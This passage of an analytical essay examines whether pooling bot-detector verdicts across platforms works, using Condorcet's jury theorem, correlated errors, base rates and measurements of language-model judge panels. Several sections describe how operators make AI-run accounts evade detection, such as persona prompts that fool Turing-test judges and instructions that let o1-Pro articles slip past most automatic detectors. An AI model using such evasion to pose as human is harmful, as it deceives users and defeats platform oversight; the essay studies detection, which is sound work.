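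Base rates matter for strong detectors too. TRACE-Bot's precision and recall on Fox8-23 imply that it flagged 98.7% of the AI-operated accounts and about 1.8% of the human ones, which makes it 56 times as likely to flag an AI-operated account as a human one. On a platform where 2% of accounts are AI-operated, 53% of its flags would be correct. On BotSim-24 it was 22 times as likely, and at that ratio 31% of its flags would be correct. Both results are for operators whose accounts were represented in its training data.

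The reports that La Gatta and colleagues collected are a real case of pooling to which the same calculation can be applied. Bots were 26% of all accounts in the experiment. The last column keeps the likelihood ratios but assumes that bots were 2%.

| Reports against an account | Accounts | Share that were bots | Likelihood ratio | Share if bots were 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 228 | 17% | 0.6 | 1% |
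| 1 | 30 | 47% | 2.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 19 | 63% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 4 | 7 | 86% | 17 | 26% |

More reports mean more evidence, which supports pooling. But four reports, which looked close to conclusive in the experiment, would be wrong three times in four at the lower base rate. The true ratios may be lower still, because most of the 225 human accounts belonged to people who took no active part, and others have little reason to report an idle account. The last row also rests on only seven accounts, and 38 of the 80 bots drew no reports.

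### Turning a bad detector round

A defender of the argument can accept that many detectors are worse than chance and reply that this does no harm, because we can reverse their verdicts, as the weighted vote does. On this view, only a detector exactly at chance is useless, and few detectors will be exactly at chance.

The mathematics is correct, but overall accuracy doesn't show which detectors to reverse. The students in the Mastodon experiment were 42% accurate, so reversing their verdicts would give 58% accuracy in that sample. But the reversed verdicts would flag 77% of the bots and 91% of the humans, so a flag would be evidence that the account was human. On a platform where 2% of accounts are AI-operated, the reversed verdicts would be about 10% accurate. The test for reversing a detector is whether a + h, the share of AI-operated accounts it flags plus the share of human accounts it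 clears, is below 1. For the students, it was 1.14.

Some detectors do worse than chance. La Gatta and colleagues tested a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. After training on a 2017 dataset, it flagged 40% of the bots and about 63% of the humans, possibly because a random forest of the same design was used to police the network during the experiment, which gave the bots an incentive to avoid being flagged by it. Reversing its classifications would have raised accuracy from 38.5% to 61.5%.

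Testing whether a detector is better than chance requires a fair number of labelled accounts, meaning accounts already known to be run by an AI or by a person. A detector that is right 40% of the time about some kind of account will still be right about most of nine labelled examples in 27% of cases, and so look better than chance. With 101 examples, the risk falls to about 2%. These figures are the same as for a majority vote, because the calculation is the same, and they assume that the detector's errors on the examples are independent.

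Anyone with that many suitable examples can get a better result by retraining the detector. When the researchers retrained the random forest on labelled accounts from the campaigns, it reached 71.9%, ten points more than reversal would have given.

The most serious difficulty for the reply is that the examples must also resemble the new accounts. When trained on two other datasets, the same random forest flagged 65% of the bots and 71% of the humans in one case and every account in the other. Its direction was not stable enough to measure once and rely on. Katyal's text classifier had an AUC of 0.842 on the original accounts, but this fell to 0.466 when Katyal pushed the bots' text features towards typical human values. Someone relying on labels from before the change would have trusted the classifier. Even someone who knew about the change would have gained little, since reversing the scores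 gives an AUC of only 0.534. An operator who imitates humans well pushes a detector towards chance, where reversing its scores does not help.

Labels are also likely to come from the wrong operators. In *TeleTwin*, a study of coordinated campaigns on Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out that researchers often rely on platform takedowns and suspensions, which are incomplete and biased towards what platforms already detect. A detector will tend to look good on accounts that detectors caught, so such labels would count against reversing it even if it was failing badly on all other accounts. For a new operator, the labels needed to decide this may not exist, since, as La Gatta and colleagues note, nobody can tune a detector on a campaign before the campaign has started.

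## One operator as a common cause of the verdicts

Condorcet's second premise requires the platforms' verdicts to be statistically independent once we know the true label of the accounts. The verdicts can violate this premise even if the platforms never communicate. Without communication, no verdict can influence another, but the platforms' errors can still be correlated.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The government stops them from communicating, but they still read the same public figures and rely on similar theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong at once. The figures are a common cause of their opinions, just as an operator who runs accounts on nine platforms is a common cause of the nine verdicts.

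### Three meanings of independence

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes several meanings of "independent" by what we hold fixed when we ask whether one opinion is informative about another.

If we hold nothing fixed, the verdicts of good detectors are not independent, and we should not want them to be, because each verdict is related to the truth. Suppose half of all accounts are AI-operated and two detectors are each right 60% of the time about both kinds of account. If the first returns "machine", the account is more likely to be AI-operated, so the second returns "machine" 52% of the time instead of 50%.

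Condorcet's premise holds the true label fixed. The verdicts are independent in this sense if the label is their only common cause.

The third meaning of independence holds all common causes fixed: the label, the operator's language model, its instructions, its posting habits, and any training data that several detectors share. The remaining causes are private to each platform, such as which posts its detector happened to sample. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that verdicts are independent in this sense whenever none of them influences another. Their result is a version of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle. According to the principle, if two things coincide more often than chance would explain and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the connection disappears once we hold that cause fixed.

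So nine separate platforms almost certainly have one kind of independence, but it isn't the kind that Condorcet's theorem uses, at least not in combination with the theorem's first premise.

### Jurors who share one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider an innocent person whose hair the wind has blown to the crime scene. Every juror hears the same misleading evidence, yet Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury would almost certainly acquit, which is hard to believe.

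Their explanation is that Condorcet's model leaves out the evidence and has the truth affect each juror directly. In their model, the truth affects the evidence, which then affects the jurors. They assume that the jurors' votes depend on the truth only through the evidence and are independent once the evidence is fixed. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to reach the conclusion of an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth.

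As the jury grows, the majority vote corrects individual jurors' mistakes in interpreting the evidence and becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Dietrich and List also use a simple example to show that Condorcet's premise fails here. Suppose you know that the defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake. Under Condorcet's premise, the first ten votes should not change what you expect of the eleventh.

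When accounts share an operator, the operator's model, instructions and habits play the role that the evidence plays for a jury. A detector cannot directly observe that an account is AI-operated. It classifies what the operator's setup produces, and if that looks human on one platform, it will probably look human on the others. The comparison with a jury is imperfect because each platform has a different account, whose posts give the detector some new material, but all of that material comes from the same source.

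A single instruction to a language model can affect how often people recognize it as a machine. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at UC San Diego, ran Turing tests in which two separate groups of judges chatted with GPT-4.5, a language model from 2025. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reproduces their results with and without an instruction to adopt a persona. The table shows how often each group correctly identified the machine.

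| Judges | Without the persona | With the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People recruited online | 57.9% | 24.5% |
| Students | 72.3% | 30.8% |

Both groups were right more often than not without the persona and wrong more often than not with it. A majority vote across the two groups would therefore have tended to catch the model when it had no persona and miss it when it did, and a larger panel would have made both outcomes more certain. These were people judging conversations, and platforms have other evidence, so the percentages don't carry over. But the experiment shows that a change by the operator can turn separate groups of judges from mostly right to mostly wrong.

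### The tension between independence and competence

Holding the operator fixed makes the verdicts independent, as the theorem requires, but the first premise, that each detector is more likely to be right than wrong, must then hold for that particular operator. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that we can usually justify either premise, but not both at once.

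For one fixed operator, we can safely treat the detectors' verdicts as independent, but we don't know whether the detectors are better than chance on its accounts. If nearly every platform returns "human", the detectors are either very accurate or very inaccurate here, depending on whether the accounts are in fact human. We can't tell which without the true label, which is what the vote was meant to determine.

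Now suppose we draw an operator at random from all operators. We may reasonably believe that the detectors are right more often than not across this group. But the operator varies from case to case, and a wrong verdict from one platform suggests that we have drawn an operator whose accounts are hard to judge. The verdicts are therefore no longer independent given the label.

The argument for pooling looks sound if we assess the detectors' competence for a randomly chosen operator but their independence for a fixed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between these two assumptions, in which holding more facts fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that the judges are competent in every case.

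Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 paper gives a theorem that allows for this tension. The theorem still assumes that detectors are independent given the common causes, and that all detectors are equally accurate on any one case, but it allows them to be worse than chance on some cases. It replaces Condorcet's competence premise with the requirement that the detectors' accuracy be above 50% by any given amount at least as often as it is below 50% by the same amount. For example, cases with 75% accuracy must be at least as common as cases with 25% accuracy.

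Under these conditions, adding verdicts two at a time never makes the majority less reliable, and usually makes it more reliable. But its reliability approaches

P(accuracy above 1/2) + ½ × P(accuracy exactly 1/2),

which is below 100% unless the detectors are better than chance in every case. The reason is the law of large numbers, applied to each case separately. With enough verdicts, the majority is almost surely right on easy cases and almost surely wrong on hard ones. On neutral cases, where each verdict is a coin toss, the majority is a coin toss too, which is why they count for half. If 60% of cases are easy, 20% neutral and 20% hard, the limit is 70%.

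The premise about matching cases explains why adding verdicts does no harm. Grofman and colleagues' formula for the effect of two extra verdicts shows that the gain on a case with 75% accuracy equals the loss on a case with 25% accuracy. An equally extreme easy case therefore offsets each hard one, and any easy cases left over produce a net gain.

Without this balance, adding judges can make the majority less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe judges who are right 99% of the time on half of all cases and 49% of the time on the other half, with no cases at 51% to offset those at 49%. A single judge is right 74% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only about 71% of the time. As the number of judges grows further, the figure falls toward 50%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on each case in the second half.

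### Easy and hard operators

The same reasoning gives a simple model of cross-platform pooling. An operator is easy if each platform usually judges its accounts correctly, and hard if each platform usually judges them wrongly. Suppose that 70% of operators with AI-operated accounts are easy and 30% are hard, and that each platform's accuracy per account is 75% for easy operators and 25% for hard ones. In this model, the platforms' verdicts are independent given the operator.

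The average accuracy is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%, or 60%. A test on accounts from many operators would therefore give the same result as for the detectors in the earlier example, which were 60% accurate about everyone. But in this model the detectors are either 75% or 25% accurate, depending on the operator.

With nine platforms, the majority is right about 95.1% of the easy operators and 4.9% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 68.0%, compared with 73.3% if every verdict were independent given the label. Pooling still helps, since a single platform is right 60% of the time. With 101 platforms, accuracy reaches 70.0%, and adding more cannot raise it further. The remaining 30% are the hard operators, which the majority becomes more likely to miss as platforms are added.

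If errors were independent, two platforms would both be wrong about an AI-operated pair of accounts 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). In this model they are both wrong 21.25% of the time, so their errors are dependent. The error correlation ρ is the excess, 5.25 percentage points, divided by the largest possible excess, 24 points (40% − 16%), which would occur if the two platforms were always wrong together. This gives a ρ of about 0.22.

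Each error also makes another more likely. Before we know any verdicts, each platform has a 40% chance of being wrong. If one platform is wrong, the chance that the next is also wrong rises to 53%. After two errors it is 65%, and after eight it is 75%, because by then the operator is almost certainly a hard one. This is a numerical version of Dietrich and List's example of the eleventh juror.

The calculation so far assumes we know that the accounts are AI-operated. A platform has to infer the label from the vote, and a common cause weakens that inference even more. Suppose that human account holders divide in the same way, with 70% easy and 30% writing or behaving in ways that lead each detector to flag them 75% of the time. The table shows the factor by which each vote multiplies the odds that a set of nine accounts is AI-operated.

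| Vote for "machine" | Every verdict independent at 60% | Easy and hard cases at 75% and 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6–3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 7–2 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 9–0 | 38 | 2.3 |

A unanimous vote is much stronger evidence than a 6–3 vote if the verdicts are independent, but hardly stronger if some cases are easy and others hard. With easy and hard cases, a 6–3 vote already shows fairly clearly that the accounts look like a machine's. Further agreement confirms this, but doesn't help decide whether they belong to a machine that is easy to identify or a human who is easily mistaken for one. The multiplier can never exceed 7/3, which is the share of machines that look like machines (70%) divided by the share of humans that do (30%).

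If 2% of the sets are AI-operated, even a unanimous vote of a thousand platforms would raise the probability only to about 4.5%. This figure depends heavily on how many humans look like machines. If only 5% did, the limit on the multiplier would be 14, and a unanimous vote could raise the probability to about 22%. Dietrich and List reach the same conclusion about courts. If the shared evidence is too unreliable to meet the standard of reasonable doubt, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not meet it.

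The 70% share of easy operators also depends on which operators we count. Suppose one platform has already removed every account flagged by an earlier check that was as accurate as the verdicts in the model. The check caught three quarters of the easy operators' accounts but only a quarter of the hard operators', so hard operators now run 56% of the remaining AI-operated accounts. If the platform asks other platforms for verdicts on the operators of these accounts, each verdict will be right only 47% of the time on average. The majority verdict will become less accurate as more platforms join, falling towards 44%. Pooling would have worked better before the check.

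Operators can also adapt to detectors, which raises the share of cases that are hard to detect. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt language models to be indistinguishable from people.

### Why the correlation alone does not decide

The error correlation alone does not predict how well pooling works. The table compares four groups of operators, all with AI-operated accounts, and the detectors' average accuracy is 60% in each group.

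| Accuracy by operator | ρ | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% for all | 0 | 73.3% | about 98% | 100% |
| 65% for three quarters, 45% for one quarter | 0.03 | 71.6% | about 79% | 75% |
| 100% for one ninth, 55% for the rest | 0.08 | 66.3% | about 86% | 100% |
| 75% for 70%, 25% for 30% | 0.22 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 70% |

In the second group the correlation is only 0.03, which would be easy to overlook in a test. Yet a quarter of the operators are hard, so in the limit the majority is right at most 75% of the time. In the third group the correlation is more than twice as high, but no operators are hard, so the limit is 100%.

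The correlation measures how widely accuracy varies between operators, but the limit of the majority's accuracy depends only on how many operators fall on each side of 50%. If detectors are 45% accurate on one operator and 55% accurate on another, the difference adds little to the correlation. Yet with enough verdicts, the majority is almost always wrong about the first operator and almost always right about the second. An effective number of votes calculated from the correlation therefore can't be used to work out how many operators are hard.

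The limit also doesn't predict what happens with a realistic number of platforms. With nine verdicts, the third group does worst of the four, even though the majority would be right about every operator in it given enough verdicts. For most of its operators, each verdict is right 55% of the time, and a majority of nine such verdicts is right only 62% of the time. Real platforms would do better with the second group, despite its lower limit.

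The second group's majority becomes more reliable up to 53 verdicts, when it is right about 80% of the time, and then gets worse. At first, extra verdicts help more with the operators at 65% than they hurt with those at 45%. Once the majority is nearly always right about the first kind, extra verdicts help little there but continue to make it less reliable on the second kind. In the simplest model in *Independent Opinions?*, where accuracy is p on easy cases and 1 − p on hard ones, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do better whenever easy cases outnumber hard ones. They point out that this no longer follows if the two accuracies lie at different distances from 50%, as they do here.

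The accuracy of this group's majority verdict begins to decline only well beyond nine platforms, so the nine would have no reason to refuse a tenth. But the improvement from three platforms to nine would not mean that adding more will keep raising accuracy.

### Whether different platforms restore independence

One objection is that the model treats the platforms as identical, when real platforms use different detectors and collect different data. An operator whose writing deceives one platform may be detected by another from login records. If the platforms differ enough, an operator that is hard for one to detect need not be hard for the others, and their errors might be close to independent.

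The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a very large group could be almost infallible if each member produces new and independent evidence. In its example, a group of doctors each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. But something in the patient's physiology might make all the tests unreliable. A common operator could affect the platforms' verdicts in the same way, since all the platforms are testing something it has produced.

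Software engineers have studied almost the same problem. To protect aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors from programming errors, they sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews what is known about whether this works. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

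Across all the groups of three that Knight and Leveson could form, majority voting was still about ten times as reliable, on average, as a single version. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Pooling can therefore be worthwhile on average even when errors are clearly dependent, but a particular group of platforms may not benefit.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had proposed an explanation in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and teams that never speak to one another will still tend to fail on the hard ones. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, the probability that two versions both fail is

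(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Replacing inputs with operators gives the figure found above, 0.16 + 0.0525 = 0.2125.

The extra term matters most when errors are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. Because the inputs differ in difficulty, they fail together on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as many. So even if two platforms each flag very few humans by mistake, they may often flag the same ones.

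One objection is that platforms use different methods, which a later model by Littlewood and Miller allows for. When two versions come from different methods, the model replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. Suppose one platform judges text and another judges login records, and 30% of operators are hard for each. If the same operators are hard for both, the two platforms are both wrong 21.25% of the time, and using different methods doesn't help. If being hard for one method is unrelated to being hard for the other, the figure falls to 16%, the same as if the platforms' errors were independent. If operators that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the figure is below 16%.

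Suppose that the nine platforms use three unrelated methods, with three platforms using each. The majority is then right 70.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% when all nine use one method and 73.3% when each uses its own. As we add platforms, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the number of different methods. The limit is 70% with one method and 78.4% with three. With many platforms, each method in effect contributes one reliable vote, which is right if the operator is easy for that method. Three methods therefore do as well as a majority of three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. Two methods with equally many platforms would leave the limit at 70%, since their votes would cancel whenever they disagreed.

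The methods are probably not fully unrelated, because an operator with money and skill can work on its writing and its technical traces at the same time. Some networks that Meta found had disguised their traces. But Katyal's comparison of text with account history gives some evidence that difficulty differs between methods. Adding a detector that uses a different kind of evidence should therefore restore some of the independence that a common operator removes, and much more than adding a second detector that uses the same sort of text.

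Littlewood and colleagues note that even when three methods really differ, a majority vote among them can do worse than one method used three times. Suppose 40% of operators deceive none of three platforms, and the other 60% each deceive exactly two, split equally among the three possible pairs. Each platform is then deceived by 40% of operators, so it is right 60% of the time. But the majority is right only 40% of the time, because the other 60% of operators each deceive two of the three platforms.

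Littlewood and colleagues conclude that software engineers cannot assume any particular level of dependence between versions of a program and have to measure it. Platforms that want to pool their verdicts would likewise need to measure dependence, by running their detectors on accounts from many known operators and counting how often the detectors are wrong together. They would also need to break the count down by operator, because they could not work out from the total how many operators are hard to detect.

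## How many votes correlated verdicts are worth

If the platforms have measured their error correlation ρ, they can calculate how many independent verdicts would average out chance error as well as their correlated ones do. Survey statisticians do the same calculation when they interview several people from one household, because their answers tend to be alike.

Score each verdict 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If every detector has accuracy p, each score has variance p(1 − p) and each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. With n verdicts there are n variances and n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing by n², to get from the sum to the average, gives

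variance of the share correct = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

An average of m independent verdicts has variance p(1 − p)/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

and this m is the effective number of votes. If ρ is positive, m approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it.

In the model of easy and hard operators, ρ is about 0.22. Nine verdicts then count as 3.3, a tenth platform would add only 0.1, and no number of platforms counts as more than 4.6. The table gives other cases. (The correlation of 0.39 comes from a panel of language models described below.)

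| Error correlation | 3 verdicts | 9 verdicts | 101 verdicts | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.22 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the errors specific to each platform. With nine independent detectors at 60% accuracy, the share of correct verdicts has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In the operator model it is 27 points, and adding platforms cannot bring it below 23 points, because that much of the spread comes from the difference between easy and hard operators.

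The effective number describes this spread and is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In the operator model, nine verdicts count as only 3.3, but their majority is right 68.0% of the time, nearly as often as the majority of five independent verdicts (68.3%). The effective number can also be too high. When the detectors always catch one operator in nine and are 55% accurate on the rest, nine verdicts count as 5.4, but their majority is right only 66.3% of the time, less often than that of five independent verdicts.

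### How the errors overlap

For two detectors, the error rates and the correlation determine exactly how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this probability as

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)],

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and the second term is the excess over independence.

Suppose two platforms each flag 5% of human accounts by mistake, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will wrongly flag 1.7% of human accounts. Replacing one platform with another that halves the correlation but has twice the false positive rate only reduces this to 1.5%, because the extra false positives offset most of the benefit of the lower correlation.

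With three detectors, the error rates and correlations no longer determine how often the majority is right. If each detector is right 60% of the time, the three give 180 correct verdicts over 100 cases, and a correct majority needs at least two per case. The majority does best when exactly two detectors are right on each of 90 cases and none are right on the other ten, which makes it right 90% of the time. It does worst in the earlier example, where 60% of operators each deceive two of the three platforms and the majority is right only 40% of the time. Ludmila Kuncheva, who works on combining classifiers, and her colleagues published these limits in 2003.

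Knowing the correlation between each pair of the three detectors narrows the range of the majority's possible accuracy but leaves it wide. If every pair has zero correlation, the majority can be right anywhere from 52% to 84% of the time. Full independence, which is a stronger condition, gives 64.8%. At the operator model's correlation of 0.22, the range is 41% to 79%, and the model itself gives 63.8%. To know how accurate the majority will be, platforms also have to count how often two or more detectors fail on the same case.

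A large enough effective number does give a guarantee, however. Krishna Ladha, a political scientist, extended the jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992 and showed that a majority still beats its average member if the average correlation is low enough. A simple version follows from the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. However the errors overlap, a majority of equally accurate detectors beats a single one if the effective number of votes is more than

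1 / [1 − 1/(2p)]².

At 60% accuracy, the condition requires 36 effective votes, so ρ must be below 0.028 even with an unlimited number of platforms. At 80% accuracy, it requires only about seven, and ρ can be as high as 0.14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since pooling helps in the operator model even though its effective number of votes is far below 36. But for weak detectors with ordinary amounts of correlation, the effective number alone doesn't guarantee that pooling will help.

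### The one-factor floor

The operator model has only two kinds of operator, but difficulty probably varies by degrees. A standard way to model this comes from credit risk, where one recession can make many borrowers default at once. Li and Hai (2026) apply it to panels of language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

Translated to detectors, the model gives each one a hidden score

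√λ × W + √(1 − λ) × ε.

W is a shared factor, such as how human the operator's setup looks, and ε is the detector's own noise. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verdict is correct when the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative standard normal distribution. This cutoff makes each detector right with probability p. λ is the correlation between the detectors' hidden scores, and it is higher than ρ, the correlation between their verdicts.

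As detectors are added, the private noise averages out, and the majority is right whenever √λ × W is below the cutoff. The majority's error rate therefore approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√λ),

which is above zero whenever λ is.

For detectors with 60% accuracy and an error correlation ρ of 0.22, λ is about 0.34. Dividing the cutoff of 0.253 by √0.34 gives 0.43, so the error floor is Φ(−0.43), or about 33%. An unlimited panel would therefore be right 67% of the time, slightly less than the 70% limit with two kinds of operator. Using ρ instead of λ in the formula would give an error floor of 29%, which is too low.

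Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that no rule for combining votes can get below this floor when the two labels are equally common and detectors err in the same way on both. They estimated that λ averaged 0.55 for language models answering yes-or-no versions of medical questions and 0.90 for models judging whether film reviews were positive. At λ = 0.90, an unlimited panel of models that are each wrong 6% of the time would still be wrong about 5% of the time.

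The normal distribution of W is a reason for caution about the floor. It has no upper limit, so the model assumes that some operators are hard whenever λ is positive. Correlated errors don't prove that any are, as the earlier comparison of four groups of operators showed. For language models, the assumption looks reasonable. Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version of the model using only pairs of language models, and it predicted fairly well how often many of the 12 language models would be wrong on the same medical question.

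### How correlated real judges are

The largest measurements of shared error come from language models judging things other than accounts, such as whether a claim is true or a program works. They apply most directly to platforms that prompt a language model as the detector, and by analogy to other kinds of detector.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Each model was right about two thirds of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had erred independently, with the same individual error patterns, the majority would have been right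 about 94% of the time.

The panel also did no better than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Using models from different developers hardly helped. Models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different ones, and in each of the three most correlated pairs the models came from different developers. Kohli also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which raised the average correlation to 0.46. Human annotators did better, and ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

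Kohli attributes only 7% of the shortfall from 94% to some items being harder than others. That figure probably understates the effect of difficulty, because Kohli counts an item as hard when the human annotators disagreed about it. An item can be easy for people but hard for every language model, just as an operator can be hard for every detector to catch. The human majority may also be a questionable standard for ambiguous sentences, but the nine models still counted as only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

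Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models asked to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The average λ between openly available models from different families was just under 0.6. At 80% accuracy, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.36, which is close to Kohli's figure even though the tasks and most of the models were different. The error floor for such a panel is about 14%, compared with a 20% error rate for a single model.

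Each model also judged the same items three times, with some randomness in its answers. Typically, the repeated answers were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the loss. A platform would gain equally little by running one detector three times on the same posts.

The best number of votes to require depends on how common each kind of case is and how serious each kind of error is. Li and Hai combined both kinds of error into one weighted loss, chose thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold to minimize the weighted loss, while assuming independent errors, reduced it to 52.5, and accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.8. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from replacing the simple majority. The two loss-based methods still chose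 different thresholds in 41% of cases, so a platform that assumed independence would often choose the wrong threshold, even if this increased the average loss only modestly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This measure doesn't carry over directly to human-or-machine verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same account are always the same, but it suggests that the models have common reasons for their errors. Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87%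 of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Platforms that buy detectors from different vendors could likewise be buying nearly the same detector.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. As in the example of the two platforms, the error rates mattered as much as the correlation.

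### Panels that worked

Some panels have done much better than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had five people judge 300 articles, half of them AI-generated. All five often used language models for their own writing. The most accurate judge made 12 errors, but their majority vote was wrong on only one article. The five wrongly labelled human-written articles as AI-generated 42 times in total, but no three of them made that mistake on the same article.

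One expert caught 87% to 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a more advanced model at the time, and none when o1-Pro was instructed to avoid typical signs of AI writing. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The other four relied more on other clues, such as the flow of an article or whether its quotations sounded natural, and each still caught at least 87% of the articles written under those instructions. Because the articles that fooled one expert rarely fooled the others, the majority vote caught every article in that batch.

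The same articles provide some direct evidence about automatic detectors, and it is less encouraging. Russell and colleagues ran five of them, two commercial and three open-source. On ordinary GPT-4o articles, four of the five caught everything. On the o1-Pro articles written to avoid detection, they caught the following:

| Detector | Share of disguised articles caught |
| --- | --- |
| Pangram | 90% |
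| GPTZero | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23% |
| Binoculars | 7% |
| RADAR | 0% |

At these rates, a majority vote of the five detectors could have caught at most 30% of the disguised articles, no matter how their errors overlapped. A platform that used Pangram alone would have caught three times as many. Changing one prompt had made an easily detected operator hard for most of the detectors to catch at once.

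The human panel's success does not transfer easily to platforms either. Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The four people with little experience of writing with language models did barely better than chance. The texts were articles of up to 1,000 words, far longer than most posts, and the models that wrote them date from 2024. A majority of judges this accurate would do well even if their errors were moderately correlated, so the single error in 300 articles is not strong evidence that the experts erred independently.

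In an older experiment, reported in *Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012), groups of people who were less well chosen as judges voted on whether profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren were real. The fake accounts predate language models, and people ran many such accounts by hand. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about AI-operated accounts today, but the way the votes combined is still instructive.

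| Group | Real profiles judged fake | Fake profiles judged real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese experts | 0% | 3% |
| US experts | 0% | 9% |
| US crowdworkers | 2% | 19% |
| Indian crowdworkers | 0% | 50% |
| Chinese crowdworkers | 0% | 63% |

Voting almost eliminated false positives in every group, but it did not stop the weaker groups from missing fakes. In simulations with more crowdworkers, the share of missed fakes stayed level in the US group and rose slightly in the other two. The jury theorem predicts this when most voters are wrong about a large share of the fakes.

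Removing poor voters worked much better. With only crowdworkers who had been right at least 70% of the time, every group missed 10% of the fakes or fewer. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers used the same answers to select the workers and to test them. But experts also caught most of the fakes that fooled the crowdworkers, and very few profiles fooled both groups, so changing the judges helped with cases that adding more crowdworkers had not fixed.

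### When every detector agrees

If human users vary as operators do in the model, nine unanimous "human" verdicts multiply the odds that the accounts are human by only 2.3, compared with 38 if the verdicts were independent. Nine "machine" verdicts raise the odds of a machine by the same factor of 2.3. A platform that initially considered human and AI operation equally likely would still see a 30% chance of a machine after nine "human" verdicts, compared with 2.5% under independence.

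Nine detectors that are each 60% accurate are all wrong about once in 3,800 cases if they are independent, but about once in 44 in the operator model. Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

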